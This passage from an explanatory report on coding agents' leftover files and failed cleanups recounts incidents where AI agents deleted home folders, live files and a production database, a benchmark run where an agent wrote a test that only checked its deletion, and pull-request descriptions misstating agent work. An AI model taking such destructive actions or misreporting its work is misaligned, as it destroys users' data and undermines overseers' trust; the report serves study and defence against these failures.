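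In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the harm because it looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal. An installation script replaced the project's settings and credentials files with default values, and the agent judged the new contents safe. A program meant to correct settings files reset them instead, and the agent mistook the changes for corrections. YoloFS was still holding back all three sets of changes, so the user could have rejected them.

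These results suggest that many agents miss damage because they never see it, which fits the public reports in which most agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. *The Helpful Agent Problem* also supports this explanation. When an automatic check told agents that their edits had broken another team's code, they could keep granting favours in safer ways.

The YoloFS experiment is small, and it gave the agent both a list of changes and an easy way to undo them, so it can't show how much the list alone helped. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. A real installation can change thousands of files, and one wrongly deleted file would be much harder to spot in a list that long. The models tested are also several generations old, and newer ones may do better with or without the list.

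The researchers had planted the scripts and programs that caused all the harm, so none of it came from the agent's own failed attempts. An agent is likely to be surprised when a formatter deletes documentation, but not when a list of changes includes a debugging script it wrote itself. Seeing the script there might still remind the agent to delete it. A timeout raised while testing an idea is more like the three cases the agent accepted, because a changed setting is easy to mistake for part of the repair.

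## Cleanup attempts that destroyed data

Leftovers usually have to be deleted, but deleting the wrong thing can do far more damage than the leftover did. In the four cases below, Claude Code was removing unneeded files or cloud resources, or building a tool to do so, when it destroyed a developer's home folder, working files or live database. All four cases were publicised, so they show how such accidents happen but not how often.

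### A folder named "~"

Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it by running `rm -rf ~`, according to Docker, a company that offers sandboxes for agents, in its account of a GitHub issue from 28 November 2025 (Claude Code issue 12637). In the shell, `~` is shorthand for the user's home folder, so the command targeted the home folder instead. The `-rf` options make `rm` delete a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

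The shell replaces the tilde with the path of the user's home directory before it starts `rm`. If the user is called Anna, `rm` receives `/home/anna` instead of the folder inside the project that the agent meant to delete. Quoting the tilde or writing `./~` would have deleted the right folder.

Docker doesn't explain how the folder was created, but misplaced quotation marks can create one. The shell doesn't expand a quoted tilde into the home folder's path, so a script that creates `"~/backups"` makes a folder named `~` in whatever directory it runs in. The blogger at barish-me.pages.dev did this without any agent, noticed the odd folder and typed `rm -rf ~` out of habit. The command wiped the blogger's home folder on a server, including the login keys, and the blogger avoided being locked out only because a session was still open.

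Zhong and colleagues also list issue 12637, but they give the command as `rm -rf*`, so its exact form is uncertain. Both accounts attribute the deletion to shell expansion, and neither includes whether the user recovered any files.

A similar-looking, better-known case happened ten days later, when a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. Docker's account of this case doesn't mention a folder named `~`, and nobody knows why the agent added the home folder to the list. According to Docker, the user recovered nothing, because the Mac's drive had already erased the freed space.

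### Links from a test copy into live files

A folder can contain links to other folders. A program that deletes a folder and its contents has to decide at each link whether to remove only the link or also delete the contents of the folder it points to. One kind of Windows link, the junction, looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the same computer.

In September 2026, a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files after following junctions to them. The post has since disappeared, so the details come from press reports of one person's account. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the developer had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. The agent had to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly, but the eleventh required the agent to rebuild a test copy of the project,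 and the old copy contained 614 junctions that pointed back to the live files.

The project's own script could build the copy but couldn't refresh an existing one, so the agent wrote a cleanup script to remove the old copy, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The cleanup script had a safeguard against following links, but it failed, and the reports differ on why. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report, says that the script refused to follow symbolic links but that a junction is a different kind of link. TechRadar's second report says that the script protected the linked folders themselves but not the folders inside them. Both explanations could be true, since a script can leave a junction in place and still delete the contents of the folder it points to.

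The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. The reports also disagree about the 7,332 files that were not live. Centrum.cz and TechRadar's first report say that these belonged to the old test copy and that the agent meant to delete them. TechRadar's second report describes them as files "successfully copied" from the old copy. Centrum.cz's account is more likely, because the old copy contained exactly 7,332 ordinary files and the script was meant to remove that copy.

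The agent noticed the damage itself and told the developer to stop and read its message. By then the script had also deleted most of the project's Git history. Git's index, its list of files, still contained 7,221 paths, but the stored contents were gone. The developer admitted not having properly used GitHub, which could have provided a second copy. Commenters suggested file recovery software and Windows' built-in shadow copies. According to DonanımHaber's Turkish report, *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, no firm information emerged on how much the developer recovered.

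An earlier report on Zhong and colleagues' list describes the same failure. While removing extra working copies of a project, Claude Code followed junctions out of them and permanently deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

A check that looks only at the text of a path can miss links in the same way. The path `test/data` appears to be inside `test` even if `data` is a link to a folder somewhere else. *The blast radius principle* (2026), a blog post with code for checking deletions, recommends finding the path's real location first. Its author admits getting this wrong in an earlier version.

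### A safety test aimed at the home folder

Developer Sebastien Guillemot's agents kept filling his disk with gigabytes of files in `/tmp`, the temporary folder on Linux. He asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, to give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, which would be deleted automatically. This ended with the loss of his home folder, as Guillemot (2026) describes in *Bad news*, a series of posts from 26 August.

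Fable pointed out that an agent left open for a week might lose files it was still using. It wrote a script to detect running agents, which Guillemot found too complicated. Fable then started an unrequested review to look for flaws in its own design. The review twice triggered Anthropic's automatic safety filter, which switched the session first to Claude Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 recognised that a symbolic link in `/tmp` could cause the cleanup to delete files elsewhere. To prevent this, it wrote a delete script meant to work only inside `/tmp`. It then ran the script on Guillemot's home folder to test whether it would refuse a target outside `/tmp`.

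Guillemot's posts say only that the protection didn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives a more specific explanation. The check correctly identified the home folder as dangerous. But tests normally finish by deleting the files they created, and this test's cleanup step used the same variable name as the test itself. In simplified form, the mistake would look like this:

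```
target="$HOME"
check_path "$target"    # correctly refuses
rm -rf "$target"        # meant for the test's own files
```

If this explanation is right, the check worked, but the last step bypassed it and deleted the folder. Using a harmless folder as the forbidden target would have tested the same thing.

Guillemot stopped the process too late. Tom's Hardware reported a loss of 700 GB, including a week's work. Only the agents' session logs and `/tmp` were left, with all the clutter he had wanted to remove. That clutter helped him recover most of his data. Many of his files were on GitHub, and Codex pieced others together from fragments in places such as Git data, the session logs and `/tmp`. A daily backup would have made this unnecessary, but he didn't have one.

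Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model contributed, since Fable might have noticed the reused name. A single run isn't enough to check this, and newer models have made a similar mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), described a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files in Codex. In the most common case, the model tried to set the `HOME` variable to a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review.

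Sottiaux didn't explain in the statement how the mix-up occurred. The new value may have applied to only one command. A later `rm -rf "$HOME"` in a fresh shell would then use the original value and delete the user's files instead of a temporary folder.

### Duplicate cloud resources and an older state file

Terraform is a program that creates and removes cloud resources, such as servers and databases, according to a written description. It records the resources it manages in a state file. If that file is missing, Terraform runs as if no resources exist yet. Its `destroy` command deletes the resources listed in the state file, so running it with the wrong file deletes the wrong resources.

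Alexey Grigorev used Terraform to run the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online learning community, on Amazon's cloud service AWS. In February 2026 he wanted to move a second website there. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the course platform's setup, although Claude Code advised keeping the two separate. His post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes what followed on the evening of 26 February:

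1. Grigorev had a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. When Claude Code ran Terraform, it began creating resources that already existed. He noticed the long list and cancelled the run, but some duplicates were already in place.
2. He asked the agent to identify the new resources with AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those.
3. While the agent worked on this, he copied the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer. He pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
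4. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it couldn't finish the deletion with the AWS tool and would use `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created the resources. He thought this made sense and let it continue.

Because the older state file described the course platform, the command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers, along with the automatic database snapshots. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

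The agent's reasoning in the last step would have been sound before it swapped the state files. At that point, the state file on the new computer should have listed only what the cancelled run had created, so `terraform destroy` would have removed the duplicates and left the platform alone. By restoring the older file, which was accurate about the platform but predated the duplicates, the agent overwrote the best available record of what it was supposed to delete.

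Press reports simplify this sequence. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop that confused the automation about what was safe to delete. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* says the agent destroyed the setup to rebuild it correctly. Grigorev's own account shows that the missing file caused only the duplicates, and that the agent chose `destroy` to clean them up.

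In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says that he teaches Terraform and knows the course platform's setup very well, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the accident either. He could have read the list of resources before they were deleted, but he had left the agent to run the commands.

Around midnight he paid for a higher level of AWS support, which raised his cloud costs by about 10%. Support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables had 1,943,200 rows. He rebuilt the rest of the platform with Terraform.

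### How the cleanups chose what to delete

Each of these cleanups relied on something other than a record of what the agent had created to locate the leftovers, and it pointed to the wrong place.

| Leftover | What the cleanup went by | What a record would have listed |
|---|---|---|
| Folder named `~` | Its name, which the shell replaced | The folder's full path inside the project |
| Old test copy | Everything reachable from its top folder | The copy's own 7,332 files |
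| Files from the safety test | A variable that still held the home folder | The files the test had created |
| Duplicate cloud resources | A state file from before they existed | The resources created by the cancelled run |

A record of what an agent created helps only if it is detailed enough. The agent that made the folder named `~` apparently knew its name, but the shell replaces a bare `~` with the path of the home directory. The full path would have been safe, because the shell doesn't replace a tilde in the middle of a path. A record of only the test copy's top folder would have led to the same deletion, because links inside it pointed to the live files. The cleanup needed a list of the individual files, or at least of the links.

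Several shorter entries on Zhong and colleagues' list have the same weakness. In one, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` in a project's main folder instead of its build folder, destroying the Git history and at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else. In another, Codex discarded a user's unrelated edits to make a pull request "clean", apparently treating every uncommitted change as unwanted.

Another report on the list describes a mistaken cleanup with a different cause. A user asked Claude Code to remove a folder only if it was empty, but the agent deleted it with files inside, and those files turned out to be unique. The agent had the right folder but ignored the condition. A list of its own files would have helped only if it had checked the list.

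Docker blames the way agents run, with all of the user's permissions and nothing between the model's decision and the shell. It has a commercial interest in this view, but a sandbox that hid the home folder would have prevented two of the four losses. The sandbox might not have protected the stock-options project if the live files had been in it along with the test copy. A sandbox on Grigorev's laptop would not have saved his database either, because Terraform needed access to his AWS account.

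The developers who got data back mostly relied on copies that the deletion couldn't reach, such as Guillemot's files on GitHub and the snapshot that AWS still held. Copies stored with the originals were lost too, including the stock-options project's Git history and the snapshots in Grigorev's account. Docker describes how Anthropic's agent Cowork deleted 15 years of family photos while organising the desktop of investor Nick Davidov's wife. Davidov had allowed it to delete temporary Office files. Because it used terminal commands, the photos never went to the Mac's Trash. Davidov recovered them only because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days and that period hadn't run out.

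## How to clean up safely after an agent

The easiest way to remove an agent's leftover files is to tell the agent to delete them. This takes one line in the prompt, but it relies on the agent to remember what it created and delete the right files. Safer methods keep a record outside the model and check each deletion against it.

### Instructions to delete temporary files

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains that the company's models may use new files, especially Python scripts, as a temporary scratchpad, and that this can improve their work. For users who want fewer files left behind, it offers a sample instruction to remove temporary files, scripts and helper files at the end of the task. The instruction covers only new files, so an agent could follow it fully and still leave behind a timeout it raised, a package it installed and a server it started.

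Another sample instruction, for users who want Claude Opus 4.6 to be more careful, tells the model to ask before deleting files and not to discard "unfamiliar files that may be in-progress work". If a prompt contains both samples, it's unclear whether the agent should ask before deleting its own scripts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) includes the full Codex prompt at the time, under which the agent must never revert changes it didn't make unless the user asks, and must stop and ask if it notices unexpected changes. A later version published by Tech Dev Notes still has the rule against reverting other people's changes. If the user has turned off approval requests, the agent may add tests and scripts to check its work, but must remove them before handing control back to the user ("Just remove them before yielding"). The agent isn't allowed to ask for approval in this mode,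 so nobody confirms these deletions.

An earlier Codex prompt, which Baoyu reposted in *System Prompt of Codex*, also covers running programs. The agent must wait for every terminal command to finish, or stop it, and then leave the project folder clean according to `git status`. But the agent must also commit its changes, and `git status` shows a clean folder whether a stray script was deleted or committed.

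Anthropic has since moved away from detailed rules. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company cut over 80% of Claude Code's built-in prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One of the old rules discouraged planning documents and intermediate files. Anthropic doesn't say whether the evaluations count leftover files, so the newer models could be leaving more of them without lowering their scores.

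### Evidence on cleanup instructions

No published study appears to have measured whether such instructions reduce the files, settings or processes an agent leaves behind. Public reports of agents ignoring instructions can't show this either. walkinglabs compares two ways of running a 12-week app project and reports 103 stale items without regular cleanup and 11 with it. It doesn't name the project or explain how the items were counted, so the comparison is only anecdotal.

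The closest measurement concerns old code. *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into the current versions, breaking tests that had passed. Agents had to find and remove the planted code, which averaged 257 lines in 16 files across the 200 tasks.

On 40 of these tasks, the researchers also replaced the explicit cleanup request with a general request to repair the program. The agents then removed about half as much of the planted code:

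| Model | Planted lines removed when asked to clean up | Planted lines removed when asked only for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% |

The score for repairing broken tests changed much less, by at most 6.3 percentage points. Asking for cleanup therefore greatly affected what the agents deleted but barely affected the test results. The same may be true of an agent's own leftovers, though these should be easier to find because the trajectory shows the agent creating many of them.

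Asking an agent to clean up doesn't make the cleanup safe. Even the best model on the full set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra, got all the tests to pass in only 23% of the tasks. Across seven models, 115 runs broke a test file that had passed before, about one in seven of the runs where this was possible. In one run, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current program still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone. The test passed. An agent that confirms its cleanup by checking that a file no longer exists makes the same mistake.

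Telling an agent exactly which lines to delete helps, but it can still make mistakes. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 200 code changes that consist entirely of deletions. The prompts became increasingly specific, first stating that the task was to delete something, then pointing to the region, and finally listing the exact lines. The success rate changed little until the model had the exact lines, and then reached 80.5%. Most of the remaining failures came from deleting too much or adding code. A program that deletes exactly the listed items would avoid these mistakes, but the list would have to be right.

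Training may also help. Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,800 examples of deletion to a small model's training, and the rate at which it left required deletions undone fell by 13.9 percentage points. They call this a proof of concept, since they tried only one size of model.

### Scratch directories, regular cleanup and handover notes

A scratch directory is a folder where the agent puts all the temporary files from one session. On Linux, `mktemp -d` creates a folder that has an unused name and that other ordinary accounts can't open. This avoids the name collisions and exposed files that fixed names such as `/tmp/t1` cause on shared machines. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex can by default write to the current folder and to temporary folders such as `/tmp`, so it can create a scratch directory in `/tmp` without extra permission.

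The scratch directory's path should have its own variable, such as `AGENT_SCRATCH`. Reusing an existing variable is dangerous, as shown by the `HOME` mix-up that OpenAI described and Willison quoted. The directory also can't contain everything, because other programs usually write packages, settings and logs elsewhere.

SE-ML's *Cleanup & Hygiene* recommends cleaning up after each step, after each task and periodically across the whole project. Cleaning up after each failed attempt also helps with troubleshooting. If the agent in the sales-report example had put the timeout back to 5 seconds before its third attempt, the final test would have checked the repair without that change. The old value would also still have been in the agent's recent context. Periodic cleanup is riskier because by then nobody may remember why a file exists. SE-ML also warns against removing failing tests without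 permission, since they may point to a real fault.

walkinglabs advises making cleanup scripts safe to run repeatedly, so that a retry after an interruption does no harm. One of its examples is `rm -f /tmp/debug-*.log`, which causes no error if the files are already gone. But this command selects files by name, so it would also delete the logs of another session running under the same account. Another line in the same script restores a settings file to its last committed version, which would discard any edits the user hadn't committed.

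If anything remains after cleanup, the next session or person needs a handover note. Anthropic recommends progress notes for long tasks, and its example lists what the agent fixed and what it should do next. The note also needs to include the location of anything still in place, the reason for keeping it and the person who can approve its removal. For example, it might record that a test server is still running on port 8081 because the fault appears only after several hours.

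The note should come from a record of the agent's changes, because an agent's own account can be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found pull request descriptions that understated the work or listed changes the agent hadn't made. Only 1.7% of pull requests had serious mismatches, but those took 3.5 times as long to merge.

A tidier project may save a later agent some work without making it more likely to complete its task. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same projects. On the cleaner versions, agents read 7.1% less text and went back 34% less often to files they had already edited, but they completed about the same share of tasks (91.3%, compared with 92.1% on the messier versions). The study varied code quality, so it doesn't measure the effect of stray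 files or processes.

### Automated checks and human review

A check that runs outside the model works even if the agent fails to follow its instructions. At the end of a session, a script can run `git status --short --ignored`, compare the result with a list saved at the start, and fail if it finds a changed file that the task didn't call for. If the sales-report task allowed changes only to `report.py`, the script would flag `config.yaml`, `debug_db.py` and `debug.log`. The script has to run on the machine where the agent worked, because Git doesn't send ignored files such as `debug.log` to a build server.

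Checks based on common patterns find fewer leftover files and changes. SE-ML suggests looking for temporary files by endings such as `.tmp` and `.bak`, but neither debugging file in the example has such an ending. It also suggests automated rules against debugging statements such as `print(`, which would flag output a program is supposed to print. Adding temporary files to Git's ignore list keeps them out of commits but makes them easier to overlook.

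Building the project on a fresh machine can show whether it runs with only the packages it declares. This exposes a hidden dependency on a package the agent installed, but doesn't remove that package from the original machine.

A person still has to judge the changes that a script can't classify. The reviewer should see the complete list, including new files and changes outside the project, because a description of the repair may omit the changes that need attention. For example, a reviewer who sees `config.yaml` on the list can ask why fixing a missing month of sales required a longer database timeout.

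Harnesses can also block some dangerous deletions. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a filter in Codex that rejects commands such as `rm -rf $HOME` regardless of the user's approval settings. OpenAI extended the filter on 16 July 2026, two days after the first reports of GPT-5.6 deleting files. *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (Renascence, 2026), a news brief, reports that OpenAI later patched the fault behind those deletions. A filter that checks only a command's text can't detect where a variable such as `$target` points, so the deletion itself also needs a check.

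### A deletion procedure

The following procedure is based on the documented failures. It isn't a published standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A program outside the model should keep the record and carry out the steps.

1. When the agent creates an item, record its full path, the session and a fingerprint of its contents. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. Update it whenever the agent edits the file.
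2. At the end of the session, consider only items in that session's record.
3. Skip any item whose fingerprint no longer matches, because someone else may have changed it.
4. Follow all links in the path to find the item's real location. Skip the item if this is outside the scratch directory.
5. Show the user the resulting list of full paths.
6. Move the approved items to quarantine, a folder where they wait for a fixed time, such as a week, before deletion.
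7. Report everything that was left, including unrecorded files in the scratch directory.

Suppose the agent in the sales-report example had worked for a user named Anna and used the scratch directory `/tmp/agent-7f3a`. At the end of the session, the program finds these five files:

| File | In the record | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/agent-7f3a/debug_db.py` | Yes | Unchanged since the agent's last edit | Moves to quarantine |
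| `/tmp/agent-7f3a/timings.csv` | Yes | Different contents, because Anna added notes | Stays |
| `/tmp/agent-7f3a/sales.csv` | Yes | A link to live data in `/srv/shop` | Stays |
| `/tmp/agent-7f3a/march.csv` | No | Nothing to compare, because Anna saved the file there herself | Stays |
| `/home/anna/shop/test_march.py` | Yes | Outside the scratch directory | Stays |

Only one of the five files moves, and Anna gets a list of the other four. She can quickly decide whether to keep the test and remove the link. This is deliberately cautious because a file deleted by mistake may be impossible to recover, while a leftover one takes up only a little space and attention.

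The same reasoning favours deleting only files listed as leftovers, rather than everything missing from a list of files to keep. dev.ua's *Codex deleted S3 storage, leaving 34KB of 3TB of data* describes a developer who wanted to clear hundreds of gigabytes of surplus files from cloud storage. The plan was to collect all the file references in a database and delete any stored file without one. The script Codex created deleted almost everything, although the data was later saved. With this approach, any reference the script misses can lead it to delete a needed file, whereas a missing entry in a list of leftovers only leaves some clutter behind.

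Quarantine gives people time to notice a mistake. If a program fails because a file has moved, someone can put the file back. The quarantine folder should be on the same drive as the scratch directory, so that moving a file changes its path without copying its contents. The files still take up space on that drive, which matters if it is nearly full. The user should change any password contained in a quarantined file, since anyone who can open the folder could still read it.

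The record of which files the agent created is the hardest part to get right. Shell commands don't report every file they create, so the harness has to compare the files before and after each command or use an operating system monitor. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record, because a mistaken entry could lead to the deletion of a file the agent didn't create. Even with a good record, someone could replace a file with a link after the cleanup program checks it and before the program moves it, so the program should check again before the final deletion.

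Recording a running program's start time along with its process number makes it much less likely that cleanup will stop the wrong program. Linux reuses process numbers, so a script that relies only on the number 4812 might stop an unrelated program. Changed settings need to be restored to their old values. If the agent changed only the timeout in `config.yaml`, deleting the file would remove all the other settings too.

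### Owner labels and expiry times

Some resources have to outlast the session, such as a test database that a colleague needs to inspect the next day. Most cloud providers allow labels on servers, databases and storage. A useful label lists the resource's owner, the session, the purpose and an expiry time, after which a scheduled program may remove the resource. The owner should be a person or team, because the agent can't answer questions after its session ends.

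Expiry times limit how much a forgotten resource can cost. If the charges built up evenly, a one-week expiry would have cut the $2,400 bill for the forgotten cloud environment to about $92.

But an expiry time is a guess about future use. Suppose an agent creates a test database on Monday and sets it to expire after 48 hours. On Tuesday, a colleague connects the staging site to it. On Wednesday, the scheduled program deletes the database, and the staging site stops working. The label was accurate when the agent wrote it, and the program followed it. Guillemot's plan to delete temporary files automatically carried the same risk.

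A longer expiry time makes it less likely that a resource still in use will be deleted, but it also keeps unneeded resources running. A better compromise is to warn the owner before the deadline, let them extend it, and block the removal of any resource with recent connections until a person has looked at it. When the time runs out, the cleanup program can first stop a server or cut off access to a database without deleting its data. Resources without a label should go on a list for review, because someone may still need them.

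### Which logs to keep

Cleanup can destroy evidence, so a sensible compromise is to delete scratch files after quarantine but keep the trajectory, the creation record and any logs used to rule out a cause, such as `debug.log` in the sales-report example. Someone should remove any passwords from these records before moving them to a separate, access-restricted place and giving them their own expiry date.

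An agent's logs can also wear out a drive through repeated rewriting. Tutorial of Life (2026), a blog, describes a report from a Codex user whose main drive had written about 37 terabytes in 21 days, mostly for Codex's logs. The drive held only one terabyte, so most of this must have been rewriting. Because rewriting doesn't necessarily fill a drive, a check of free space might not reveal the problem.

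Reading old logs can also be dangerous if a program treats their contents as commands. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Windows user who asked Codex on 4 August 2026 to examine earlier session files. The files contained Codex's own safety instructions, which included a destructive command. Bash ran that text as code and deleted the user's home folder. An agent that needs old logs should open them with a tool that only reads files, and never insert their text into a shell command.

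## Returning files and the agent's memory to an earlier state

Cleanup requires knowing which changes to remove, unless the attempt ran on a separate copy of the system. In that case, the user or the harness can delete the whole copy when the attempt fails. This works only if the copy includes everything the attempt might change, and most methods leave something out.

### Working copies, containers and layered filesystems

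The command `git worktree add` creates a second working copy, a folder with its own version of a project's files and the same Git history. An agent can test an idea there, and deleting the folder removes the agent's edits and new files. Anything outside the folder is still shared. Had the agent in the sales-report example used a separate working copy, deleting it would have removed the script, the log and the longer timeout, but not the query-timing package. A new working copy also lacks files that Git ignores, such as local credentials, so the service may not run there until someone adds them.

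A container gives programs their own files, processes and network ports. Deleting it removes the packages installed in it and stops any servers left running there. However, people often connect the real project folder to the container so that finished work is saved there, and any edit to that folder immediately changes the real files. Zhong and colleagues point out that users of Docker and Bubblewrap, two programs that isolate agents in this way, also have to choose the accessible folders at launch and recreate the container or sandbox to add another.

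A layered filesystem combines two layers into what looks like one set of files. The lower layer holds the original files and is read-only, while the upper layer collects changes. OverlayFS, the version built into Linux, copies a file to the upper layer when an agent edits it and applies the edit to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, OverlayFS adds a marker that hides the original. Emptying the upper layer discards all the agent's changes to the files.

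The upper layer records only the combined result of all changes, so discarding the second attempt and keeping the first requires starting a new layer between them. Extra layers slow down file lookups, and in Zhong and colleagues' tests, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers became too long for the Linux kernel. Renaming a large file is also slow, since OverlayFS copies its entire contents.

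Some filesystems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, have built-in snapshots, but these work only on drives that use the filesystem's format. A snapshot doesn't separate one person's changes from another's, so rolling back a shared folder would also discard whatever colleagues had written since the snapshot.

### What rewind covers in current coding tools

Several coding tools have a rewind command that returns the files, the conversation or both to an earlier point in the session. According to the tools' documentation, they differ in how they treat changes made by shell commands:

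| Feature | Changes made by shell commands | The user's own edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, rewind | Stay | Normally stay |
| Gemini CLI, rewind | Stay | Stay |
| Qoder CLI, rewind | May stay | May stay |
| Copilot CLI, rewind | Undone within the workspace | Undone within the workspace |

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, but Anthropic says these checkpoints track only changes made with the file editing tools. Claude Code usually can't undo edits by sub-agents. It also skips files that are links and shows a warning with the number skipped. By default, it deletes a session's saved files about 30 days after saving the last one.

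In the sales-report example, the user gave a single prompt, so the only checkpoint is from before the first attempt. Rewinding to it would remove the repair along with the failed attempts. It would also leave `debug.log` and the package behind, because a script wrote the log and a shell command installed the package.

Google describes similar limits for rewind in Gemini CLI, and Qoder, which makes another coding agent, warns that its rewind may not undo shell changes. Gemini CLI also has a separate, broader feature that, according to Google's *Checkpointing*, saves all the project's files in a hidden Git repository before an editing tool changes anything. Restoring that snapshot should also undo later shell changes to those files. But the feature is off by default, and only the editing tools trigger a snapshot, so an attempt made entirely through the shell wouldn't get its own snapshot.

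Copilot CLI's rewind undoes changes made by shell commands, but it also undoes changes the agent didn't make. GitHub warns that it restores the entire workspace, including files the user edited by hand, and deletes every file created since the snapshot, whether or not Git tracks it. That would include a colleague's new files. GitHub also warns that a rewind permanently removes all later snapshots and session history, so the user couldn't reverse it by returning to a later snapshot.

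### How YoloFS holds back changes

YoloFS, a filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, also covers shell commands. It is a layer between the agent and all the files on the machine, including those outside the project.

1. **Staging.** When the agent opens a real file to write to it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and directs the agent to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS only hides it from the agent. Renaming a file changes the path the agent sees, without copying the contents.
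2. **Journal.** YoloFS adds a line to a journal whenever a path starts to lead somewhere else, such as to a staged copy or to nothing. The line includes where the path led before. Further writes to the same staged copy don't need a new line.
3. **Snapshot.** After each command, YoloFS marks a snapshot in the journal and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent edits a staged file again later, YoloFS makes a new copy, so the version from the snapshot survives.
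4. **Return.** The agent can go back to any snapshot. YoloFS uses the journal to rebuild that state, then records the return as another line. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so the agent can recover them if going back was a mistake.
5. **Commit.** The user reviews the remaining changes and then commits them to the real files, discards them, or leaves them staged. YoloFS rejects commit requests from the agent's own commands.

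Suppose a project contains `report.py` and `march.csv`. The agent corrects `report.py`, then runs a script that unexpectedly deletes `march.csv`.

| Step | Added to the journal | Files the agent sees | Real files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | `report.py` now leads to staged copy 1 instead of the original; snapshot 1 | Corrected `report.py`, `march.csv` | Old `report.py`, `march.csv` |
| Deletion | `march.csv` now leads to nothing instead of the original; snapshot 2 | Corrected `report.py` | Old `report.py`, `march.csv` |
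| Rollback | Return to snapshot 1 | Corrected `report.py`, `march.csv` | Old `report.py`, `march.csv` |
| Commit by the user | Nothing needed for this trace | Corrected `report.py`, `march.csv` | Corrected `report.py`, `march.csv` |

The script never touched the real `march.csv`, so nobody has to recover it.

Returning to a snapshot drops every later change. To avoid leftovers, the agent has to return to it after each failed attempt and before the next. If it goes straight on to an attempt that works, the repair and the leftovers are staged together. The user would then see the longer timeout and the package's files in the list of changes and have to notice that the repair doesn't need them.

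### Results on 112 routine tasks

YoloFS helped an agent undo damage in the earlier experiment with 11 hidden side effects. Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the system interferes with ordinary work. They gave agents 112 tasks that each required one file operation, such as reading, moving or deleting. The files were inside the project, outside it, or behind links.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Average number of times the user had to respond |
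|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

When Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, YoloFS cut the number of interruptions by more than half because it didn't ask about changes inside the project, which the user could still reject later. For files outside the project, it asked about the path, and the answer applied to any command that used that path. Codex interrupted the user as rarely as Claude Code with YoloFS did, because it asked only when a command had to run outside its sandbox.

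A program simulated the user and approved every request, choosing "don't ask again" where it could. The test therefore shows how often people would have to respond but not whether they would make good decisions. The tasks also involved no trial and error, so they can't show how well YoloFS works in a long troubleshooting session.

YoloFS added little overhead. Reading and writing a one-gigabyte staged file was at most 2% slower than on Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. In a longer test, the researchers built the Linux kernel, applied a series of changes and rebuilt it after each one. YoloFS matched Ext4 except for 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end, while OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS. Snapshots didn't slow normal file operations, but commits take longer as the number of snapshots grows. The first write to a large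 file may also cause a delay, because YoloFS has to copy the file.

### What restoring files can't undo

Once an agent has read a password, restoring files doesn't remove the password from the conversation or from the model provider's servers. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent reads anything in the home folder, unless the user has already set a rule for that path. If nobody answers in time, it denies access, but if the user approves the request, the agent can still read any secret in the file.

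Restoring files also can't undo sent messages or requests to cloud services. Reversing their effects requires a new action, called a compensating action, which isn't always available. A test server started during an abandoned attempt can keep running after its files are gone, since YoloFS doesn't restore processes. DeltaBox, a research system that Zhong and colleagues mention, can return both files and running processes to an earlier state.

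Staging can also cause conflicts on a shared system. When the user commits, YoloFS replaces the real copy of each changed file with the staged one. If someone else has edited the same file in the meantime, the commit could overwrite their work. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts for other systems to handle.

### Outdated context after a rollback

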